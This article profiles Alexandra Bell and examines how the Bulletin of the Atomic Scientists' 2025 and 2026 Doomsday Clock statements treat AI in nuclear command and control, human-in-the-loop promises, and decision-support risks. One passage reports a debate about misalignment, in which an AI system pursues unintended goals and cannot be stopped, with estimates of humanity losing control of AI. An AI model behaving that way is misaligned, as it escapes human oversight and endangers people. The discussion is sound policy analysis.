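# Alexandra Bell of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on AI and Nuclear Risk

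## Who is Alexandra Bell, and who sets the Doomsday Clock?

Alexandra Bell is an American nuclear policy expert and former diplomat. Since February 2025 she has been president and chief executive of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit that publishes a magazine of the same name and maintains the Doomsday Clock. The Clock, updated yearly, symbolises how close humanity is to a catastrophe of its own making, expressed as time left before midnight. In January 2026 it stood at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been, partly because of artificial intelligence.

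People listen to Bell on AI and nuclear weapons partly because of the Clock, which draws press coverage every January, and partly because she dealt with Russian and Chinese officials on nuclear risk when she worked in government. Her expertise is in treaties and how governments bargain over weapons. She is not a computer scientist, and none of her posts before the Bulletin was in AI. In a New York Times interview, *It’s 89 Seconds Until Doomsday and Her First Day on the Job* (Katrina Miller, 2025), she said that nuclear experts will not find the solutions alone this time and have to talk with specialists in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and climate.

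### A career in arms control

Bell told Miller that she comes from Tuxedo, North Carolina, which has no stoplights. She studied history and "Peace, War and Defense" at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, then took a master's degree in international affairs at the New School in New York, according to *New keeper of atomic Doomsday Clock is an EHHS grad from Tuxedo* in her local paper, the Hendersonville Lightning. Between the two degrees, she served in southwest Jamaica from 2001 to 2003 with the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas volunteer service.

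Her first jobs in nuclear policy were outside government, as a research assistant at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and as a project manager at the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that pays for work on reducing nuclear danger. Ploughshares was still setting up its Washington office when she arrived. In Ploughshares' 2025 interview *Raising Awareness and Building Community is Key to Reducing Nuclear Threat*, she recalled working on a kitchen stool with her computer on the counter and her feet in a cabinet.

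In 2010 she moved to the State Department, where she worked until 2017 as a political appointee chosen by the Obama administration rather than a career civil servant. She advised the bureau responsible for arms control and later the office of the Under Secretary who oversaw it. The Cipher Brief lists her last title there as Director for Strategic Outreach, while Just Security's *Alexandra Bell* lists it as senior advisor to the Under Secretary. Much of her work was persuasion, starting with the difficult campaign to ratify New START.

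The United States and Russia signed the New START treaty in 2010. It limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, roughly those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers, and it let each side inspect the other's bases. Two thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty. Bell was one of the officials who worked to secure the votes, and the Senate approved New START in December 2010. The two governments extended the treaty once, in 2021, for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A few days earlier, the experts who set the Clock had cited the treaty's coming end as one of their reasons for moving the hand, as Sarah Starkey (2026) reported in the Bulletin's press release.

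When the Obama administration ended in 2017, Bell became senior policy director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and of its partner organisation, the Council for a Livable World, which campaigns in Congress against nuclear weapons. She held that post until Joe Biden's inauguration on 20 January 2021, when she became a Deputy Assistant Secretary of State. OpenSanctions, a database of public officials, took that start date from her State Department biography.

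In the new job, Bell worked on nuclear affairs. She managed the Office of Strategic Stability and Deterrence and the Office of Multilateral and Nuclear Affairs, according to the University of Colorado's *Meet Alexandra Bell* (2025), the announcement of a talk she gave to students. "Strategic stability" is the diplomats' term for a balance in which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. From September 2021 to March 2022, she also led the whole arms control bureau as its senior official.

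During the last two years of the Biden administration, Bell led the American delegation to the P5 Process, talks among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). Miller described the process in early 2025 as the only forum in which Washington, Moscow and Beijing were still discussing how to reduce nuclear risk. That experience is probably the best reason to take Bell seriously on what nuclear powers might agree about AI. But as a deputy assistant secretary she spoke for the government, so her remarks from those years, including some on AI in Geneva in 2024, stated US policy and may or may not have matched her own views.

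### The appointment and the 2025 Clock

The Bulletin named Bell president and chief executive on Monday 3 February 2025, according to Miller's interview in the Times that day and a report in the Hendersonville Lightning. Her predecessor, Rachel Bronson, had left in January. Bronson had held the post since February 2015, according to *Rachel Bronson*, her page on the Bulletin's website.

The exact day Bell was named matters only for deciding how much of the 2025 Clock statement to attribute to her. The Bulletin announced that setting, 89 seconds to midnight, on Tuesday 28 January, six days before it named her. The press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025), quoted five members of the board that sets the Clock and a guest, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, but did not mention Bell. Miller spoke to her that week, so the Bulletin had evidently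 chosen her by about then, but she had no public part in the announcement. She defended the result afterwards, telling Miller that a move of a single second was an indication that every second counts.

A year later, when the Bulletin announced the 2026 setting on 27 January, Bell moved the minute hand in front of the cameras.

### The Bulletin and its Clock

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group of University of Chicago scientists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. The Chicago scientists had helped build the first atomic weapons in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. After the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they wanted to push fellow scientists to shape policy and to help the public understand what the bomb meant. They also expected other inventions to cause trouble on the same scale, further "dangerous presents from the Pandora’s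 Box of modern science", in a phrase still used in the Bulletin's *About us*. Today the magazine covers nuclear risk, climate change and what it calls disruptive technologies, including AI.

The Clock first appeared two years after the Bulletin's founding, on the cover of its magazine. The artist Martyl Langsdorf first considered using the letter U, for uranium. She changed her mind after listening to the scientists argue, because their urgency struck her more than the physics did (CNN, 2018, citing the Bulletin's tribute to her). She drew the hands of a clock close to midnight, like the countdown to an explosion. She set them at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye", according to a history of the Clock on the website Middle East Transparent.

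For the next quarter of a century, the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided whether to move the Clock's hand. He was a scientist who spoke fluent Russian and talked constantly with experts inside and outside governments. He based his decisions on those conversations and explained them in the magazine. When he died in 1973, the decision passed to a board. That board has been called the Science and Security Board since 2008, when a vote split the Bulletin's old board of directors into that board and a Governing Board. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page gives this history and lists the board's duties.

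The members' first duty is to set the Clock. They also advise the magazine's editors, follow the risks in their fields, look for new contributors and speak to the press in coordination with the president. They are physicists, climate scientists, public health specialists and former officials. According to CNN, they meet twice a year, in June and November, and the announcement follows in January. Before setting the time, they consult a second body, the Board of Sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates at the time of the 2026 setting. Sarah Starkey (2024) explained when Rose Gottemoeller joined the sponsors that they recruit new members themselves from among prominent figures in science and security. Gottemoeller headed the State Department's arms control bureau when Bell joined the department in 2010.

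A written statement accompanies the board's decision. John Mecklin edited the 2025 statement and the 2026 one, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The Bulletin has since announced a new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger.

The Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock, not Bell. She runs the Bulletin, including its publishing, programmes and public events, and explains the board's decision to people who will never read its statement. It is less clear whether she has a say in the board's discussions. When Bronson was president, the Bulletin listed her among the board's members, which suggests that the president at least sits with them. Even so, the Bulletin credits the decision to the board as a whole, so it would be a mistake to treat a sentence in the statement as Bell's own.

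Bell has welcomed new members to the board on the Bulletin's behalf. In July 2025 she compared one of them, Jill Hruby, who had run the agency that maintains America's nuclear warheads, to a number one draft pick. Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin joined in June 2026. Lewis studies Asian nuclear forces and also serves on a testing team at the AI company Anthropic, a connection relevant to the board's future statements on AI. Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber security and AI, had already served a term from 2016 to 2025. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin’s Science and Security Board* (2026), Bell said his knowledge matters more as nuclear risks and disruptive technologies "continue to intertwine".

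The Clock's time is a judgement that a group of experts reach by discussion. It does not measure a probability, and the original setting of seven minutes was chosen for graphic design reasons. The settings show readers at most the direction and rough size of a change. The Clock stood at 90 seconds to midnight in 2023, 89 in 2025 and 85 in 2026, and Bell remembers it at five minutes when she entered the field. Daniel Holz, the physicist who chaired the board in 2025, said the Clock's purpose was to start a global conversation. Bell told Ploughshares much the same, and sees it as a yearly chance to talk to millions of people about the risks and then about what they can do.

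### How a nuclear decision works, and where AI could enter

The worry about AI in this field concerns nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the orders. In outline, satellites and radars pick up what may be a missile launch, and officers check whether the signal is real and pass a warning upwards. The leader hears their assessment and the military options, then decides whether to fire. In the United States, the president alone has that authority. If the leader decides to fire, a coded order goes to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who check that it is genuine before they act.

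Bell told Miller that intercontinental missiles can reach anywhere in the world in about 33 minutes, and detecting an attack, checking it and sending orders each take up part of that time. The leader may have a few minutes to decide. Bell insists that the big threats are connected, but she personally ranks the nuclear one as the most dangerous because it could unfold so quickly.

AI could be used at any stage of the chain: to detect launches in sensor data, judge whether a warning is real, predict what an adversary will do, rank options for the leader, or route and check the order on its way to the forces. Most of these uses are decision support, meaning that the software gathers, filters or interprets information, or suggests options, for a person who then decides. Software that launched missiles by itself would take over the decision, leaving no person able to refuse.

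The usual safeguard against such a launch is to keep a human in the loop, which means that a person must take or approve a decision before a system acts on it. This rules out the worst case but offers much less protection when a program is used for decision support. Suppose a program reports that an attack is almost certain and recommends one of three responses, and the president has six minutes to decide. The president still makes the decision, which satisfies the rule. But the program has determined which facts the president sees and how alarming they look, and there may be no time to check its work.

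At the 2025 Clock announcement, Lin asked how and when, if at all, AI should support decisions on nuclear use, even if a human always makes the final one. He returned to the subject in October 2026 with the psychologist Paul Slovic in a Bulletin article, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), which gives their views and not the board's. They argued that today's AI is dangerous enough. In a crisis, they wrote, it could amplify the blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and bury decision-makers in information, all of which could happen with a person in charge at every step.

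## What do the 2025 and 2026 Clock statements say about AI and nuclear weapons?

In both statements, the Science and Security Board's main worry about AI was what governments and armies might connect it to. The board stated the nuclear danger more sharply in 2026 than in 2025, but gave fewer facts about what nuclear powers were doing with AI. It moved the Clock's hand four seconds in January 2026, compared with one second in 2025.

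### January 2025: from 90 to 89 seconds

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025) discusses AI first in its section on disruptive technologies. The board noted that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had started an intense public debate about whether AI could end civilisation. It called the idea that such models were an existential threat on their own "highly speculative", but wrote that the dangers would grow with each new generation. It reasoned that software cannot physically harm anyone unless it is linked to a device that acts on the world or to people who act on its output.

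If that is right, weapons are the most worrying links. The board cited several reports of AI in targeting systems in Ukraine, and others of Israel using an AI system to list targets in Gaza. The US military was asking contractors to build AI into the command and control of its non-nuclear forces and planned to deploy thousands of non-nuclear autonomous weapons within two years. The board was particularly concerned about lethal autonomous weapons, which find and destroy targets without a person intervening.

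The board's evidence about nuclear weapons themselves came from two public statements. One was that Russia was planning to put AI into its nuclear command and control. In the other, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear use, but that AI might conceivably become part of the decision-support systems. The board did not say what Russia's AI would do, which matters because software that recommends targets poses a very different risk from software that sorts radar data.

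The written summary raised the question of how far governments would let machines make military decisions. In the launch comment that Dombovari recorded, Lin asked the broader question of how far they would let machines "make or support" such decisions. He also asked how to think about lethal autonomous weapons, but proposed no weapons policy. He warned that AI could worsen the disorder in public information.

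The board was fairly hopeful about regulation in 2025. It praised the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, although Donald Trump had revoked the order on 20 January 2025, eight days before the board's announcement. The board said the challenge for further rules was getting governments to agree first on the domains, such as the military or biotechnology, where common rules could apply, and then on what the rules required and how to carry them out. It did not apply this analysis to nuclear command and control, where it would have been most useful.

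### January 2026: from 89 to 85 seconds

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) discusses military AI in detail in a separate section, *Disruptive technologies* (2026). The board considered the use of AI for logistics and planning relatively benign. It said AI could be a problem in command and control, especially in decisions to use weapons, and most of all in nuclear command and control.

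The 2026 statement next repeated, word for word, the previous year's sentence about the remark by the head of Strategic Command. It kept the word "recently", although the remark was by then at least a year old. Yearly reports often reuse text, but anyone who read only the 2026 version would have thought the remark was new.

The next sentence is new. Even with a human always in the loop, the board wrote, "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems could present a serious danger". A black-box system is one whose users cannot see how it reached its output. Elsewhere in the statement, the board noted that language models still "hallucinate", meaning that they present false information as fact. The two points are stronger together, because an officer might rely on a system that is sometimes wrong and cannot show why. But the board did not say how much dependence is too much or how to measure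 it, so a government could accept the warning without changing anything.

In 2026 the board cut Ukraine and Gaza from the passage on military AI, along with the discussion of lethal autonomous weapons and the two challenges for regulation. The main text instead says that the United States, Russia and China are building AI into their defence sectors despite the dangers. The board also dropped Russia's plan for AI in nuclear command and control, an omission that is harder to understand. The plan was the most concrete nuclear item in the 2025 statement, and the board neither withdrew it nor said what had become of it. Without it, the only specific evidence on nuclear AI in 2026 was the old American remark.

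The board also dropped the phrase "highly speculative," which it had used to describe the threat from AI on its own. But it did not call that threat real or likely. It wrote only that there was a significant public debate about AI's potential risks.

The board also no longer sounded hopeful about regulation. It criticised the Trump administration for revoking the order on AI safety, called this a "dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety" and added that other major powers had similar priorities. The EU's act had come into force, but the US government and industry lobbyists were pressing Europe to delay or weaken parts of it.

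The most useful addition in 2026 is the board's request that Washington, Beijing and Moscow hold talks, in pairs or in larger groups, on "meaningful guidelines" for AI in their militaries, particularly in nuclear command and control. In 2025 the board had asked them for good-faith talks about global threats in general. The new request is modest, since guidelines fall well short of a treaty or a ban, but it is addressed to the three governments that matter most and gives them a specific subject to discuss.

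The board's nuclear section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), did not take up the request. It mentions AI once, in a list of great-power races that also includes settling the moon. It proposes that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits and negotiate further, that all nuclear adversaries discuss their doctrines and plans, and that no country resume explosive testing. Talks about plans could cover AI, but the board did not say so. The board's process may explain the omission. Daniel Holz, the University of Chicago physicist who chairs the board, has said that its experts write papers in separate groups before they all meet.

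### Disinformation and pathogens

AI also counts towards the Clock in two ways that have little to do with weapons systems. One is disinformation, where the board reused whole sentences from 2025 but strengthened some of the verbs. In 2025, the board wrote that AI's distortion of public information "may be an important factor" in stopping the world from dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In 2026, it wrote that this distortion "will likely remain an important obstacle". It also wrote in 2025 that deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos, "could" have serious effects, and in 2026 that they "will" unless someone introduces controls.

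In 2025 the board's examples were Chinese and Russian campaigns around the 2024 US elections. In 2026 it added President Trump, who had shared AI-generated videos announcing the "medbed", a supposed health care breakthrough from a conspiracy theory about UFOs. The board connects these examples to nuclear weapons indirectly, arguing that societies need a shared set of facts to deal with any large threat. It also noted that disinformation campaigns accompanied the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, but it did not attribute those campaigns to AI.

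In 2025 the board also warned that advances in AI had raised the risk of terrorists or governments designing biological weapons for which no countermeasures exist. It said governments and scientists were reluctant to restrict AI in biological research because they feared missing breakthroughs, but none of its five recommendations on biological threats mentioned AI. In 2026 it repeated the warning and recommended that countries cooperate to reduce the chance that anyone uses AI to create biological threats. It also credited AI with much better predictions of how proteins and other biological molecules are structured and interact.

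### How well does the Clock measure AI risk?

Nobody can say how much risk a second on the Clock represents. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who has chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, called the number "frankly arbitrary" (quoted in Gizmodo, 2022). In a February 2026 interview with Liron Shapira for the online show Doom Debates, Holz said that the process involves no mathematics. He is trying to write a "doomsday equation" that would make the reasoning explicit. So far, he has found that the result depends heavily on how the dangers interact, because even a weak link between two of them can radically change the total.

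The scale also leaves little room to show increases in danger. The furthest the hand has ever been from midnight is 17 minutes, in 1991, which New Statesman (2023) compared to scoring risk from 1 to 100 and never going below 99. Joseph Cirincione, a former president of the Ploughshares Fund, where Bell once worked, worries that the Clock has less impact when it is so close to midnight. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), he asked what a move of a few seconds is supposed to mean.

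Mediaite's opinion piece *Stop Taking the ‘Doomsday Clock’ Seriously* cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war, when the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight. This is a fair criticism if the Clock is supposed to show the danger on a given day. It is less damaging if the Clock tracks longer trends, since the crisis was over in two weeks and the superpowers signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests the following year. The Clock's failure to reflect short-term changes also matters for AI, which can change a great deal between one January and the next.

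Some people who study catastrophic risk defend the Clock. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then director of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepted that there is little data on events that have never happened, but thought the board's scientific and political analysis was solid. The Oxford Martin School's *Climate change has kept the Doomsday Clock ticking* argues more narrowly that it is much easier to say whether a risk has gone up or down than to estimate its size, and that the Clock only needs to get the direction right.

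Even the direction of the Clock's movement is hard to interpret for AI alone, because the Clock combines all the dangers into one setting. The Breakthrough Institute's *Risk and Time in the Anthropocene* discusses an essay by Will Boisvert that raised this problem before AI was prominent in the statements. Boisvert questioned whether one clock could measure both sudden risks, such as nuclear war, and slow ones, such as climate change. Adding AI makes the problem worse. The 2026 statement covers three conflicts involving nuclear powers, the end of New START, record temperatures, the loss of public health expertise and the spread of autocracy, as well as AI. The board did not say how many of the four seconds were due to AI or to any of the other dangers.

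Holz's defence is that the dangers cannot be separated. He gave Shapira the example of an AI system in nuclear command and control that hallucinates and starts a war, which would be both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI one. His argument works well for AI and nuclear weapons, where the two risks are the same event, but less well for AI-designed pathogens or deepfakes, which the board could assess separately.

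A clock for AI alone would not solve the problem of scale. The business school IMD has one, the AI Safety Clock, which is unconnected to the Bulletin. According to Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks*, the AI Safety Clock stood at 29 minutes to midnight when the Doomsday Clock stood at 90 seconds. Those readings don't show that AI was about twenty times safer than the world as a whole.

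Some of the board's judgements are political. In 2026 it wrote of President Trump's "war on renewable energy" and of "meat-ax" cuts to research budgets. Reasonable people differ on its complaint that Washington put innovation ahead of safety, which is a view about priorities that no measurement could settle. *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026), a news report carried by PBS, described the Bulletin as a "science-oriented advocacy group". The charge of party bias is weaker, because in 2025 the board also faulted the outgoing Biden administration for showing little will or ability to reduce nuclear dangers. Cirincione made the opposite complaint, telling 404 Media that experts' wish to seem non-partisan would keep the Bulletin from discussing Trump's mental fitness. At the announcement the speakers criticised Trump repeatedly but, as Cirincione had predicted, did not discuss his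 mental state.

Shapira thinks the statements understate the risk from AI. He puts the chance of humanity losing control of a superintelligent AI by 2050 at about 50 percent, higher than his estimate for nuclear war. He objected that the board had never explicitly mentioned misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues unintended goals and cannot be stopped. That is true of the 2025 and 2026 statements, in which the dangers come from people misusing AI, relying on it too much or putting it in the wrong place.

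Holz replied that the board does discuss misalignment, and that it is one reason the board calls AI a growing concern. His own estimate of the chance that uncontrolled AI brings catastrophe by 2050 was 10 to 20 percent, with large uncertainty. A year earlier, the board he chairs had called the idea "highly speculative". Shapira told him that readers of the statement would never guess his estimate, and Holz said he would reread the statement. The board as a whole may be more cautious than Holz. Shapira played him a 2024 remark by Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential". Holz said the board has to put everything into one number and cannot show its range of doubt.

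The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' standard reply to critics is that the Clock is a symbol. In its answers to common questions, it calls the Clock a metaphor and a reminder of dangers that people must address. Bell also called it "a metaphor for the amount of danger that we're in" and a call to action, in the University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). When 404 Media asked how close the hand could get to midnight before the metaphor broke down, she said she hoped never to find out, and that "every metaphorical second counts". She also asked whether a plain statement from a group of scientists would reach as many people. It almost certainly would not, and Cirincione, despite his doubts, thinks the Bulletin would be foolish to give up the Clock.

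This is a good defence of the Clock as publicity, but it does not answer the objections about AI. If the Clock is a metaphor, "closest ever" is a judgement about the general state of the world, and people should not quote it as evidence that AI has become more dangerous by any particular amount. The board's written statements are a better guide to the danger from AI than the number of seconds on the Clock.

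### Holz on AI and the atomic bomb

Holz went further than the board in September 2026. He called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared it with the atomic bomb, saying that AI, like atomic power in its day, was a new and extraordinarily powerful technology. These remarks come second-hand from a Chinese article, 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), whose headline calls AI the atomic bomb of this era. The article cites American media reports of 25 September without naming an outlet, so the gist of his remarks is more reliable than the exact wording. When the interviewer mentioned researchers who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 10 percent, Holz said he was glad the world could at last start discussing such risks.

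Holz had drawn the comparison at more length in his conversation with Shapira, where he focused more on the scientists than on the weapon. In 1945 the Bulletin's founders were already warning of an arms race and far more powerful bombs. Holz sees AI researchers who warn about their own work as being in the same position. The comparison has limits, some of which appear in the Chinese article. Private companies build most AI, whereas governments built the bomb in secret. Physicists could predict what a bomb would do, but AI developers often cannot explain why their systems make a given decision. AI also has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.

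Other scientists in Holz's city were less alarmed. Earlier that month, computer scientists at the University of Chicago and Northwestern University advised caution but said that fears of an imminent threat to humanity were largely exaggerated, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026).

The next Clock setting is due in January 2027. Holz told Shapira he expected the board to become more specific about the different dangers of AI over time.

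## What does Bell herself say about AI in nuclear decisions?

Bell's fullest public statement on AI in nuclear decisions dates from July 2024, when she was a US official speaking for the government. Its main proposal on AI was that nuclear powers promise to keep people in control. Since joining the Bulletin, she has given a keynote on AI and security, but in interviews she mentions AI only briefly and talks mostly about treaties, China and the failures of political leaders.

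### The Geneva remarks of July 2024

In July 2024 diplomats met in Geneva to prepare for the next review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 25 July the German foreign ministry and the European Leadership Network, a think tank, held a side event about a proposed checklist for using emerging and disruptive technologies in nuclear decisions. In *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, Bell (2024) set out the American position and mentioned AI by name only twice.

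Bell first described the benefits, saying AI could give decision-makers better information and open up new ways to verify arms control agreements. She then turned to the risks of escalation and miscalculation, in which a government misreads what another is doing and reacts to a threat that isn't there. She did not explain how AI might cause such a mistake.

Her main remedy was a public promise by the United States, Britain and France, made in a paper for the treaty's 2022 review conference, to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Bell called this a "clear red line" for AI and automation, and said Washington had encouraged China and Russia to adopt it too. The 2022 paper never mentions AI, as the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*,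 so Bell was applying a general promise to AI.

Taken literally, the word "informing" extends the promise beyond the order to fire to the software that sorts warnings and ranks options. But neither the three governments nor Bell said which actions are "critical".

The other tools in the speech were older. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, proposed that the P5 set up crisis channels between their capitals, notify one another of missile launches, be open about their nuclear policies and budgets, and keep a human in the loop. Bell, who led the American delegation to the P5 talks, told the meeting that the five had not reached consensus on any of these. She also praised the "Failsafe" review, an independent study ordered by Congress of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and related systems. A country can carry out such a review by itself,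 without depending on the stalled talks. She did not say what the review had found about AI.

Most of this would have made sense in a speech that didn't mention AI. Hotlines and launch notices are Cold War ideas, and only the promise of human control was specifically about machines.

### What she has said since joining the Bulletin

On 25 March 2026 Bell gave a keynote in Chicago to a conference of people who build websites with Drupal, a free software package. The abstract, DrupalCon's *The Security Implications of AI* (2026), lists nuclear proliferation alongside the environment, public health and the global economy, so nuclear weapons were only part of the talk. Acquia, a company in the Drupal business, summarizes the talk in *When the Clock Ticks Closer* (2026), paraphrasing Bell and adding its own lessons for web developers.

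According to Acquia, Bell told the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer who decided in 1983 that his system's warning of incoming missiles was false. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm. She also described the power, water and raw materials that AI consumes, and ended by urging her audience to prepare rather than panic and to demand accountability from leaders and industry.

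The Petrov story is a good argument for keeping people involved, but it ended well because Petrov doubted the machine. An officer who trusted the screen would also have been a human in the loop, and would have passed the warning up the chain of command.

A few weeks later Bell joined two other experts for Network 20/20's *Rising Proliferation*, a podcast discussion recorded in the last week of the 2026 review conference. She said that technologies were growing faster than "our ability to understand them, much less control them", a phrase that also appears in the DrupalCon abstract. She added that AI and other disruptive technologies threatened to upend how experts had understood strategic stability for 50 or 60 years. She said little more about AI, and the host instead asked Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, about it. Pettyjohn said the US military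 wants AI so that it can act faster than its adversaries, but she worried that faster operations leave people less time to decide and make them more likely to misread each other.

Bell herself spoke mostly about the end of New START. The treaty had given each side a close view of the other's forces through about 20,000 notifications over its lifetime. Without it, she said, the two governments were also losing the "muscle memory" of negotiating.

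AI was even less prominent in her interviews about the 2026 Clock. She told Reuters, in *Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever* (2026), that the world had seen "a global failure in leadership" and that no nuclear risk had moved in the right direction in 2025. AI appears only in the reporter's paraphrase of the dangers that great-power competition makes harder to manage. Her comments in *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (Levy, 2026) covered the Clock's purpose and citizens demanding better of their leaders, but not AI.

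Bell helped to organise an assembly of Nobel laureates in Chicago in July 2025. CBS News' *Nobel Laureates, experts gather at University of Chicago* (2025) reports her remarks on the American and Russian arsenals, China's build-up and nuclear weapons in space. The assembly's joint declaration went further on AI than her reported remarks. It called on nuclear-armed states to discuss the technology's military implications, allow more time for decisions, and involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also listed Bell as a speaker at an online panel on AI in nuclear command and control.

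### Which arms control lessons carry over to AI?

Bell wants the field to be "informed by the past, but not shackled to it", as she told Miller in 2025 and repeated on the podcast. In Geneva, she connected arms control methods directly to AI by listing the promise of human control among the ordinary tools of nuclear diplomacy. The rest of this subsection is inference from what she says about nuclear weapons in general.

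Bell dislikes hearing that arms control is dead. "It's not a living entity, it's a set of tools," she told Network 20/20. Besides treaties, those tools include crisis communication, launch notification, scientific exchanges and norms of behaviour. She doesn't expect a grand bargain and would take small wins where she can. By that standard, the P5 would make progress on AI by telling one another which parts of their warning systems use it, even if no treaty followed.

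She also values talks that produce no agreement. She said New START rested on 50 years of work and lessons, and that nobody should expect China to sign something similar at the first attempt. Bell wants a sustained conversation among the five recognised nuclear powers, with separate American talks with China and Russia. AI would fit easily into these discussions, and the 2026 Clock statement calls for much the same from the three biggest powers.

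A third lesson concerns secrecy. Bell argues that when governments cannot see each other's forces, military planners assume the worst. Shanahan similarly argues that believing a rival is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising, even if the belief is false.

The use of AI in nuclear command is harder to verify than the construction of missile silos. Bell said on the podcast that Chinese officials had denied directly to her that they were expanding their arsenal, and that China had at first said its new missile silos were windmills. She could point to commercial satellite images that showed silos. Satellites cannot photograph a program running in a command bunker, and nuclear powers are unlikely to let rivals inspect one. That may be why Bell relied on declarations in Geneva, but she did not say how anyone would verify them.

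### How much is the promise of human control worth?

China took a partial step in November 2024, four months after the Geneva meeting, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, according to *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026).

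The Biden-Xi agreement is narrower than Bell's red line because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision. It is also non-binding and does not include Russia. Shanahan notes that the State Department put the broader 2022 language into a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending the Biden-Xi agreement to every nuclear-armed state, or having leaders make the promise individually if a joint statement proves too hard.

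Critics object that such promises address the easy case. Ford, who carried out the duties of the State Department's Under Secretary for arms control in 2020, calls the Biden-Xi agreement "low-hanging fruit" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026). He argues that leaders are unlikely to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Singer, who writes on military technology, agrees that the two presidents gave up something they would never have considered.

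However, the promise does rule something out. Ford, himself a former official, points to Perimeter, a Soviet system apparently designed to fire the remaining arsenal automatically if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and contact with the General Staff was lost. As far as he knows, Russia still has it. He also thinks fully autonomous nuclear warfare could have some logic once an all-out war has begun and the only aim left is to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons quickly.

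A harder problem is that nobody has defined human control. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that a second assembly of Nobel laureates and experts, meeting at the Vatican in July 2026, called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command to preserve "meaningful human control". Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* records that the meeting repeatedly had difficulty with what that phrase means.

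Conventional targeting suggests how weak human control can become even when a person approves every target. Ford cites press reports that an operator using Project Maven, the Pentagon's target-identification program, can approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. One account described operators clicking "Accept. Accept. Accept." Ford says he cannot judge from outside whether the system works badly, and it may work very well.

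### How decision support can mislead

Even a very accurate warning program can mislead the people who use it. The following example is not Bell's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a program examines 10,000 ambiguous signals, one of which is a real attack. It detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless signals.

The program will almost certainly flag the real attack, but it will also wrongly flag about 0.1 percent of the other 9,999 signals, or about ten. Officers should therefore expect about eleven alarms, each with only about a 9 percent chance of being real. Someone who has heard that the program catches 99 percent of attacks could easily think an alarm meant an attack was almost certain.

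A second system with the same error rates would help a great deal. If both raised the alarm about the same signal, they would be right about 99 percent of the time, provided their mistakes were independent. But two programs that learned from the same data, or that use the same satellite image, may both raise a false alarm over the same sunlit cloud.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report made using AI. The CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials discovered the error shortly before the operation, according to a summary of that story, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*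 (Mehta, 2026). This was ordinary intelligence work, outside nuclear command and control, but officials caught the mistake late, and it involved two nuclear powers.

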